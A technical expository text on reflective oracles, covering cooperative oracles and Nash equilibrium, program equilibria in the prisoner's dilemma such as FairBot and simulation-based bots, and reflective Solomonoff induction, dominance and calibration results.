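In *Cooperative oracles introduction*, Scott Garrabrant outlines a way to choose a better reflective oracle, which he developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each machine has a utility function, and the aim is to find a Pareto optimal oracle, meaning that no other reflective oracle would benefit some machines without harming others. If the condition covered all machines, it would rule out nothing, because for every machine there is another with the opposite utility function. The proposal therefore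 applies the condition only to the machines that a computation depends on through its oracle calls. In HiLo, a third machine that wanted both players to play 0 would not count, since neither player queries the oracle about it, and the condition would favour the equilibrium in which both play 1. Such an oracle can only choose among consistent answers, so it could not change the result in matching pennies.

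### Why the players would share an oracle

The equivalence with Nash equilibrium assumes that all the agents call the same oracle. Suppose that in HiLo, player 1's oracle always answers 1 and player 2's always answers 0. Both oracles are reflective, because each is correct about machines that call it. But player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0, so both receive nothing. Player 1's oracle was answering a question about what would happen if player 2 called that oracle too.

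Separate oracles work in matching pennies and the lopsided game, because every reflective oracle gives the same answers to the agents' queries. They become a problem when a game has several equilibria, since nothing in the agents' code ensures that their oracles select the same one.

Requiring each oracle to be correct about the machines that use the others would solve the problem, but the oracles' answers would then have to be consistent, as if they came from a single oracle. Wyeth and colleagues face this difficulty when players have different sets of actions. They consider giving each player its own oracle, but instead use one oracle that tracks which kind of output each query concerns.

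Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to justify. They regard reflective oracles as one possible model of how people stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, since people have roughly similar mental powers and cannot continue for ever. Because a program can approximate some reflective oracles, they consider the model "at least distantly plausible". The existence of such a program does not explain why two people would approximate the same oracle. Two players who ran the search described earlier would do so if they used the same ordering of queries and the same rule for choosing branches, but they would first have to agree on both.

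Wyeth and colleagues suggest some settings where the assumption is easier to accept. The clearest is an agent that predicts itself, which can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share an oracle. That would take more than shared conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, because a reflective oracle has to settle every game, including games that nobody has played.

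### Other justifications of Nash equilibrium

The same question arises in epistemic game theory, which studies what players must know or believe to play as a theory predicts. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove that two players' conjectures, the probabilities each gives to the other's actions, form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

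Games with three or more players require stronger assumptions, because two players might disagree about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players start with the same prior probabilities and that their conjectures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A shared oracle serves much the same purpose, because any two agents that query it about a third will find the same probabilities. The oracle's calls are also independent, so the other players' actions are too.

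Critics of these results ask how players could come to know each other's conjectures when they choose at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions history, evolution and culture as possible answers, especially for coordination games. With reflective oracles, even machines that know each other's complete code can have correct beliefs of this kind, but this does not explain how they would acquire them.

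The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, said that reflective oracles make it possible to model agents that reach Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". It was describing agents that learn over repeated play. The description only partly fits a single game. Each agent works out its best action without assuming an equilibrium, but the agreement between them comes from the oracle that the theory gives them.

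The two approaches also explain the probabilities in a mixed strategy differently. For Aumann and Brandenburger, nobody randomises, and the probabilities describe other players' uncertainty. With a reflective oracle, the probabilities are correct beliefs about real coin tosses. A traditional defence of real randomisation, dating back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that it hides a player's choice from an opponent. This makes sense in matching pennies but not in HiLo, where both players would gain by revealing their choices. The one-call agents can still randomise in HiLo, because the oracle may select the mixed equilibrium.

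## The prisoner's dilemma, where consistent prediction does not bring cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version below, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3. Player 1's payoff comes first.

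| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Action 1 is cooperation and action 0 is defection, and both players are one-call agents like those that played matching pennies. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 expects 2q/3 from cooperating and 2q/3 + 1/3 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1/3 for every q, so E1, the machine that compares player 1's actions, returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 0 to the query O(E1, 1/2), and player 1 defects. The same holds for player 2, so both agents receive 1/3.

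In the prisoner's dilemma, all reflective oracles give the agents the same result, whereas in HiLo some gave a better result than others. In a 2014 discussion of the truth predicate that preceded reflective oracles, a reader asked whether such agents would defect against each other. Fallenstein replied that they would, because they play Nash equilibria, but did not advocate this as desirable.

### Why identical agents still defect

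Suppose the two agents have identical code, so both submit the same query O(E, 1/2). If the oracle always answered 1, both would cooperate and receive 2/3. But E would return 1 with probability 1/3, which is less than 1/2, so the oracle's answer would be wrong.

The agents do not cooperate because Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, so E changes only one agent's action. It never compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, although these are the only possible outcomes if the oracle gives both agents the same definite answer. Each agent can predict the other's action perfectly, but treats that action as independent of its own.

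A machine that replaced both actions together would compare 2/3 with 1/3 and return 1 with probability 2/3. An agent that queried the oracle about this machine would cooperate. It is hard to say when an agent may reason this way, since it would receive 0 against a device that always defects. Some agents that predict their own actions don't need a built-in rule for replacing both actions together, because they treat their own actions as evidence about the other player's.

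*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument for cooperation to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two fully rational players in the same situation should reach the same decision, so a player that cooperates should expect the other to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality.

### Programs that copy their opponent

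Another program can use the oracle's predictions to cooperate with exactly the same probability as its opponent. It uses repeated halving to find the binary digits of the opponent's probability one at a time, and tosses a fair coin for each digit. The first time the coin and the digit differ, it stops and outputs the digit. It stops at the kth digit with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its probability of outputting 1 is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over the digits that are 1, which is the opponent's probability.

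*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) points out that when two of these programs meet, any shared probability of cooperation is consistent. If both cooperate with probability p, each receives (1 + p)/3 on average. The programs always cooperate under some reflective oracles and always defect under others.

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that selects a Pareto optimal outcome in such cases, so it would make both programs cooperate. It cannot help the one-call agents, because they have only one consistent outcome.

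*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* describes the selection in terms of "fair sets". A player's fair set contains the outcomes in which the player does not consider itself exploited. For example, a player might accept any outcome in which it cooperates no more often than its opponent. If both players follow this rule, both accept only the outcomes in which they cooperate with equal probability, and the best of these is full cooperation.

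Each fair set must come from a rule that assigns the player acceptable strategies for every outcome and meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem guarantees that some outcome is acceptable to everyone, and a further argument shows that at least one is Pareto optimal among all such outcomes.

The method can also handle conflicting demands. Suppose each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 0.7 and the other player 0.6. For each unit by which its own payoff falls below 0.7, it requires the other player's payoff to be at least 0.1 units below 0.6. If both players follow this rule, the best acceptable payoff u satisfies

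u = 0.6 − 0.1(0.7 − u),

so each receives about 0.589 and cooperates with probability 23/30. Neither gets the split it wanted, but they lose much less than they would by defecting.

The method is less useful if one player always cooperates and the other only requires that it cooperate no more often than its opponent. The second player can then cooperate with any probability, and every resulting outcome is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps one player hurts the other.

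### What cooperative oracles guarantee

The preferences of a spectator should not affect which outcome the oracle selects. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* gives an exact condition. One outcome is a stratified improvement on another for player i if

- player i is better off;
- no player on whom i depends, directly or indirectly, is worse off;
- players who do not depend on i keep the same strategies.

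With finitely many players, at least one mutually acceptable outcome allows no such improvement. We can find one by starting with a group of players who depend only on each other, choosing a Pareto optimal outcome for them, and holding it fixed while choosing for the players who depend on them.

This construction can fail with infinitely many players because there may be no first group to start from. Suppose there is a player for every integer, and each wants to output 1. Each must output 1 with half the previous player's probability, unless that probability is 0, in which case it may use any probability. If some player is the first with a positive probability, the player before it could make a stratified improvement by outputting 1 with certainty, so no outcome is optimal for everyone. The post therefore also accepts limits of optimal outcomes, including the one in which no player outputs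 1, and proves that an outcome meeting this weaker condition always exists.

A more serious problem is that one player either depends on another or does not, with no degrees in between. A comment on the post describes a third player who wants the other two to do badly and must give one of them an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. Everyone's payoff now depends on everyone's actions, so the third player's preferences count in full. Every outcome in which the copying programs use equal probabilities is then optimal again. Garrabrant agreed with the objection and had no solution.

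These results are about the players' strategies, and turning them into results about oracles requires another step. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) reports a proof that any mutually acceptable outcome comes from some reflective oracle, but the proof assumes that each player's strategy changes continuously with the other players' probabilities. The copying program meets this condition, but the one-call agent in matching pennies does not, because it switches abruptly from one action to the other.

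*Distributed Cooperation* tries to find a cooperative outcome without a special oracle. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and the players take turns ruling out cells until one remains. No other cell has a midpoint that is better than the remaining cell's midpoint for some players and no worse for the rest. But a commenter noticed that the result can be far from optimal. If the procedure chose a midpoint with payoffs (2, 2, 3), another midpoint might give (100, 100, 2.9999999). The third player's tiny loss would stop this from counting as an improvement, even though a nearby outcome gave (100, 100, 3). Garrabrant stopped writing the series of posts because a co-author planned a formal paper, and later did not intend to return to the subject.

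### Cooperation with any reflective oracle

Some programs can cooperate whichever reflective oracle they use. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability a small amount ε higher than its opponent's. Two NicerBots must always cooperate, because at any probability below 1 each would have to cooperate more often than the other.

But NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets full cooperation and receives (2 + ε)/3, slightly more than 2/3. A small change fixes this. Suppose the program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent's probability q. Its opponent then expects

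(1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q)/3.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. But against a program that always defects, both versions cooperate with probability ε and lose ε/3 on average.

A program that reacts only to its opponent's probability of cooperating cannot both avoid this loss and cooperate with itself under every reflective oracle. To avoid the loss, it must always defect when that probability is 0. If an oracle describes two copies of the program as always defecting, both will defect. The description is then correct, so a reflective oracle can give it.

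### Proof search and Löb's theorem

Programs that can read each other's code have other ways to cooperate. In a program game, each player chooses a program that receives the code of the opponent's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Defection need not be the best choice in this game, because the opponent's program can base its action on the code of the player's program.

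The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

LaVictoire and colleagues study a less fragile program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each might seem to need the other to finish its search first.

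The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some sentence of arithmetic P, it also proves P. If Peano arithmetic proves this implication, then adding "P is false" to its axioms gives a system that proves that P is not provable in Peano arithmetic. This is equivalent to the extended system proving its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the extended system is inconsistent, which means that Peano arithmetic proves P.

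Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". Peano arithmetic proves from their code that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true. It therefore also proves that if "A and B" is provable, then both are true. Löb's theorem then implies that "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds a finite proof instead of running the other, so there is no endless regress.

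The argument works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. It also explains why they don't both defect, which would seem equally consistent. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defected, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect.

If Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, when it could gain 1/3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise it could not prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

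Exploiting CooperateBot may not always be wise. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview, Oesterheld describes a player who chooses at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the program before it, so anyone who defects against CooperateBot may lose the next program's cooperation.

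FairBot as described is not an ordinary program, because no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it has a proof. A practical version would limit the length of the proofs it searches. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. A greater practical problem is that proving anything useful about a complicated opponent, such as a large neural network, may be difficult or impossible.

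### Simulation that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of looking for proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

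When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each program in the chain stops with probability ε. The last one cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.01, this takes 99 simulations on average.

The probabilities are the same as for the NicerBot variant that sometimes cooperates outright. If its opponent cooperates with probability q, a program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and two copies are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. A reflective oracle removes the need for a long chain of simulations. It would also allow ε to be 0, but the outcome would then depend on the oracle. In the interview, Oesterheld tentatively places reflective oracles somewhere between the proof-based and simulation-based approaches.

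The table shows the payoff each program receives against three opponents.

| Program | Against a copy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-call agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Exact copier with a reflective oracle | 1/3 to 2/3, depending on the oracle | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| FairBot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| PrudentBot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Simulation that stops at random | 2/3 | (1 − ε)/3 | 2/3 |

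Reducing ε makes the simulating program harder to exploit but slower, and shortcuts can create new weaknesses. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers replacing the simulated calls in an opponent's code with the answer "cooperate", then checking whether the edited program always cooperates. One program that cooperates only with players that cooperate with DefectBot passes this check, because the edit makes every player appear to do so. In a real game, the program would defect against almost any sensible opponent.

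Random stopping also fails with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program simulating two opponents would start 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations may never end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but the program may be unable to determine whom to punish, because an opponent that defects in the simulation might itself be punishing the third player.

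Their solution gives all the programs the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the players on shorter sequences, removing at least one number from the start each time, so every chain of simulations ends. Programs that share randomness this way can reach almost every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of those outcomes.

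Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considers FairBot against the simulating program. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. These facts satisfy the condition of Löb's theorem, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. Because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε, instead of with certainty.

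## A predictor that belongs to the world it predicts

In the games so far, each agent starts with a program that simulates its world. An agent that must instead learn about its world from experience needs a way to predict what it will observe next. The usual theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable world but cannot be part of any of them. With a reflective oracle, a version of Solomonoff induction can predict worlds that contain it.

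### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a universal machine reads fair coin tosses as its program and prints bits one after another. Let M(x) be the probability that its output starts with the string x. The tosses spell out a given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over the programs that print x, leaving out those that only add unread bits to a shorter one. After seeing x, Solomonoff induction assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1.

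For example, suppose only two programs remained after ten 1s. One has 10 bits and prints 1s forever, while the other has 13 bits and switches to 0s after the tenth 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the probability of another 1 is 8/9.

M dominates every computable measure μ. This means that for some number k, M(x) is at least 2⁻ᵏμ(x) for every string x, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program for μ. If μ generates the sequence, its probability for the observed bits can therefore never exceed M's by more than a factor of 2ᵏ. Each inaccurate forecast tends to increase that factor, so M can make only a limited amount of error. In symbols,

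2E[sum of squared errors] ≤ k ln 2,

where an error is the difference between M's probability of a 1 and μ's. If k is 100, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 34.7, so the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence*, attributes the original bound of this kind to Solomonoff.

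M is only a semimeasure. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then stop or loop forever. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) mentions that one can treat the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends. Solomonoff preferred to remove it by normalising, which divides M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of by M(x).

### Why the predictor is not one of its own hypotheses

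No program can compute the forecasts of a predictor that learns every computable sequence. If one could, another program could repeatedly estimate the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 to within 0.1, then print 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor would give each printed bit a probability of at most 0.6, so it would never learn this computable sequence.

Kusum explains that no program can list exactly the computable measures. A program may produce a million bits and then loop forever, and no general test can rule this out. Solomonoff induction therefore uses a larger class of hypotheses, the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. M belongs to this class, but its forecasts are ratios of two such approximations, and a ratio can rise or fall as both its parts rise. The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable, so a world that acts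 on them can lie outside the class.

A predictor with a halting oracle can cover ordinary machines, but not machines that use the same oracle. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor also consider an oracle that solves the consistent guessing problem. This oracle stops the predictor from looping, but if its answers are fixed, the diagonal proof still applies, and the predictor can't cover machines that use the same oracle.

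AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, has the same limitation. It extends Solomonoff induction to worlds that respond to actions with observations and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although for any ε > 0 there is a limit-computable version that comes within ε of the best expected reward. MIRI pointed out in its announcement of the 2015 papers that AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

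### Completing every machine

To use a reflective oracle here, we need hypotheses that it can answer questions about. Fallenstein first extended the oracle to machines that print endless strings, then found a simpler method, which *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes. In this method, a hypothesis is a machine T that reads all the bits so far and outputs only the next one. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it.

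T may fail to halt, so these products give only a semimeasure, which can be completed to a measure using the oracle. In the step version of the definition, T has one crossover point q for each history x, and repeated halving finds it to any accuracy. The completion of T gives the next bit probability q of being 1 and 1 − q of being 0. Both are at least as high as T's own probabilities for those bits.

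A machine can also draw a bit from the completion, using the method that let a program copy its opponent's probability in the prisoner's dilemma. The method takes two oracle calls on average and never runs T, so it halts with probability 1 even if T does not.

A program can list every machine, so it can also list every completion. The list includes all the measures that machines with this oracle can compute, because completion does not change a machine that always halts. Completing a faulty program also yields a full measure, so we don't need to find and discard the faulty ones. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the list includes every ordinary computable measure too, whichever reflective oracle we use. We call the measures on this list the reflective class.

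The completion depends on a machine's code, so two machines with the same behaviour can be completed differently. The definition does not guarantee that a machine which runs another machine is completed in the same way, although Leike and colleagues remark that it is. If N never halts, a machine that runs N never halts either, and the oracle can give the two machines different crossover points. To reproduce N's completion, a machine has to query the oracle about N instead of running it.

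### Oracles without a single crossover point

The looser 2016 definition allows the oracle to answer at random throughout the free zone. For a machine that never halts, the oracle could toss a fair coin at every threshold. Each search would then follow a random path and could end anywhere between 0 and 1.

Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average endpoint of these searches, which is 1/2 in this example. A machine C can produce a bit with this probability. C runs the search while revealing a uniformly random number digit by digit, and outputs 1 once the number is certain to be below the remaining interval or 0 once it is certain to be above. C halts with probability 1, so the oracle has no free zone for it, and a second search, about C, finds the average to any accuracy. The step version avoids this extra stage. Wyeth and colleagues also prefer it because the looser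 definition is hard to extend to more than two outputs.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI in 2015

Once every hypothesis has a completion, a predictor can combine them. The 2015 version by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor does this by rejection sampling. Given a history x, it

- picks a machine at random according to the machines' weights;
- calculates the probability that the machine's completion gives x, and keeps the machine with that probability;
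- starts again if it did not keep the machine, and otherwise draws the next bit from the completion.

Machines that predicted x well are more likely to survive, in exactly the proportions Bayes's rule requires. The predictor is also a machine with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the reflective class. Its hypotheses can therefore include worlds that consult the predictor.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor give the example of a world that always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability. They prove that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that a machine with the oracle can generate. This includes their example, where the probability of a 1 settles at 1/2.

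For example, suppose the predictor S has only two hypotheses, H and J. H, with weight 0.6, queries O(S, x, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. J, with weight 0.4, always outputs 1. If H outputs 1 with probability h, S's first forecast assigns probability 0.6h + 0.4 to a 1.

If this forecast were above 1/2, H would always output 0, which would make the forecast 0.4. If it were below 1/2, H would always output 1, which would make the forecast 1. The forecast must therefore be exactly 1/2, so h is 1/6.

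Suppose H is the true world. A first bit of 0 rules out J. If the first bit is 1, H's weight falls to 0.2 and S forecasts another 1 with probability 0.8. H then outputs 0 with certainty, which rules out J. Once J is ruled out, S has only H left, and S and H both assign probability 1/2 to a 1.

Reflective AIXI extends the method to actions. Each of its hypotheses is a machine that reads the whole history of actions and observations, and any bits of the next observation that have already appeared, then outputs one more bit. Some of these hypotheses describe worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state that an agent that learns it is in such a world will, roughly, play a Nash equilibrium, but this does not establish that the agent will learn it.

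The authors presented these as definitions of ideal reasoning. They ended their talk by noting that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world, so a real predictor would have to remain uncertain about some mathematical facts when it predicts other predictors.

### Why the usual weights cause trouble

Rejection sampling requires weights that a program can estimate to any chosen accuracy. A later comment on *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that the usual weights do not meet this requirement. Each weight is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of the shortest program that identifies the hypothesis. A search that finds a shorter program raises the estimate of the weight, but it may never establish whether that program is the shortest. The weights also add up to less than 1.

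Suppose the hypotheses' weights add up to 0.9. The sampler can still draw hypotheses with these weights as probabilities, but each draw has a 0.1 chance of running forever. Let m(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities the hypotheses assign to the history x. Each round keeps a hypothesis with probability m(x), so the sampler eventually outputs a bit with probability m(x)/(m(x) + 0.1). If m(x) is one in a million, this is about one in 100,000. The oracle can split the remaining probability between 0 and 1 in any way, so the forecasts could be almost anything.

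Calculating m(x1)/m(x) directly presents the same difficulty as ordinary Solomonoff induction, because a machine can only approximate the numerator and the denominator from below.

### A machine that uses its own completion

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that refers to its own completed distribution. Let ξ(x) be the probability that Q's completion gives the string x. Q is written so that, after x, it outputs bit a with probability

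m(xa)/ξ(x).

The numerator is still something Q can only approximate from below, but Q can estimate the denominator to any accuracy. This makes it possible to approximate the whole fraction from below. Q works as follows:

1. It obtains its own code, using Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It queries the oracle about Q on each earlier part of x, finds the completed probability of each bit, and multiplies them to estimate ξ(x).
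3. It calculates rising lower bounds on the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1.
4. It picks a random number between 0 and 1. As the bounds rise, it marks off new intervals for 0 and for 1, and it outputs the label of the interval that contains the number. If no interval ever contains it, Q runs forever.

Q never simulates itself. It needs its completed probabilities only for bits that have already appeared, so its forecast of the next bit does not depend on that same forecast through ξ(x).

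The proof that ξ dominates every hypothesis is short. The completion gives each bit at least the probability that Q gives it, so

ξ(xa) ≥ ξ(x) · m(xa)/ξ(x) = m(xa).

It follows that ξ(x) is at least m(x) for every string x, which also ensures that Q's two output probabilities never add up to more than 1. Since m(x) includes each hypothesis multiplied by its weight, ξ dominates every hypothesis. It also belongs to the reflective class because it is the completion of a machine.

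Suppose there are only two hypotheses. One always outputs 1 and has weight 1/2. The other tosses a fair coin and has weight 1/4, which leaves 1/4 of the weight missing. Q's first output is 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. The oracle can divide the missing 1/4 between the two outputs in any way, so the completed probability of a 1 can be anything from 5/8 to 7/8. The table assumes 3/4.

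| History x | ξ(x) | Q outputs 1 | Q outputs 0 | Q never outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Solomonoff's normalisation would keep the ratio of 5 to 1 between the first two outputs and give the output 1 a probability of 5/6. The oracle does not have to keep this ratio, so ξ may differ from the exact weighted mixture, but it still dominates every hypothesis. If the weights add up to 1, ξ equals the mixture.

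Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to describe a player's beliefs about its opponents, while Kusum uses it to study prediction on its own.

### Hypotheses built from the predictor's forecasts

Kusum proves that any measure a program can compute from ξ's forecasts also belongs to the reflective class. Someone can therefore take ξ's forecasts, change some of them by a computable rule, and obtain another hypothesis that ξ already dominates. If the rule takes k bits to describe, then on every sequence and at every time,

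ln(revised probability of the bits so far / ξ's probability of them) ≤ (k + C) ln 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. No such rule can keep gaining on ξ, even on a sequence that no machine could generate.

This matters for partial models, which restrict some forecasts and leave others open. A model might give the probability of a label for each image without predicting which images will appear. Kusum represents a partial model by two computable functions, l and u, which give lower and upper bounds on the probability of a 1 after each history. Where the model makes no prediction, the bounds are 0 and 1.

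Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at time t to the permitted interval, or 0 if the forecast is inside. If the true distribution obeys the bounds, then

2E[sum of dₜ²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds. The true distribution can be uncomputable. With probability 1, ξ's forecasts approach the permitted intervals, and the expected number of times they miss by more than ε is at most (K(l, u) + C) ln 2/(2ε²).

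The proof compares ξ with a revised predictor that moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the interval is 0.7 to 0.9, ξ forecasts 0.5, and the true probability is 0.8. The revised forecast is 0.7, which raises the natural logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurs by 0.167 on average. If the true probability is 0.7, at the edge of the interval, the average gain is only 0.082, still at least twice the squared distance between the two forecasts, 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The total gain cannot exceed (K(l, u) + C) ln 2, so the squared distances add up to at most half of that on average.

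Kusum extends the result to events over m bits, such as at least one 1 among the next seven. The bound becomes m(K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2, where K is now the length of a description of m, the events and the bounds. The factor m arises because the proof divides time into m separate series of non-overlapping blocks.

### Sequences in which every even bit repeats the previous one

In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, observe that a child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply, because the whole sequence may be uncomputable. It had been an open question for six years whether M would learn the pattern.

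Lattimore and colleagues proved that M can fail to learn the pattern. They used M's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, M's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. The normalised version does learn the pattern, along with any other computable rule that is correct whenever it makes a prediction.

With a reflective oracle, the pattern is a simple partial model. The revised predictor keeps ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and repeats the previous bit at even positions. It gains at least ln 2 each time ξ gives the correct even bit probability 1/2 or less. If the rule and the constant take 50 bits in total, this can happen at most 50 times. The total gain is finite, so ξ's probability for the correct even bit converges to 1.

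The same argument fails for M because the revised predictor has to use M's forecasts for the odd bits, which puts it outside M's class of hypotheses. If it were in the class, M would dominate it and learn the pattern, contradicting the result of Lattimore and colleagues.

Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the normalised version can learn rules that give probabilities instead of definite bits. Kusum proves that, with probability 1, ξ learns all computable rules of this kind, but the question remains open for the normalised version.

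### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability near 70% happen about 70% of the time. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor is certain to be calibrated if its own probabilities generate the data. Kusum proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence.

Suppose ξ keeps forecasting a 1 with probability 0.7, but only 60% of those bits are 1s. A revised predictor that forecasts 0.6 would gain about 0.0326 bits per forecast on average, or 32.6 bits after 1,000 forecasts. Since ξ limits the total gain of each revision, the discrepancy cannot continue forever.

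The exact theorem uses weights that change continuously with the forecast. To test calibration between 0.65 and 0.75, for example, one gives full weight to forecasts well inside this interval and gradually less weight to those near its ends. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average forecast converges to 0. A sudden cut-off at 0.65 would not work, because a program cannot always compute which side of it a forecast is on.

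The theorem covers a sequence in which each bit is the one ξ considers less likely, even if no machine could identify that bit when the forecast is almost exactly 1/2. If ξ forecast a 1 with probability above 0.6 infinitely often, none of those bits would be 1, so ξ would not be calibrated. The same reasoning works for any other threshold above 1/2 and, with 0 and 1 swapped, for any threshold below 1/2. The forecasts must therefore converge to 1/2.

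By contrast, ordinary convergence theorems usually allow exceptions. Milovanov describes how a mixture can dominate every computable measure and still keep predicting badly on a particular sequence whose bits all have probability 1/2. A calibrated forecaster can also predict poorly. For example, one that always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 is calibrated on 010101…, but it misses the obvious pattern. ξ avoids this failure because it also learns computable sequences.

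### Recovering the whole class from one predictor

Every measure that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Dominance does not ensure the converse, that a program can compute every measure in the class from those forecasts without the oracle. Kusum shows that for any measure that gives every string a positive probability, there is another that always stays within a factor of 2 of it but no program can compute from it. The second measure encodes an uncomputable list of bits in small changes to the first measure's forecasts.

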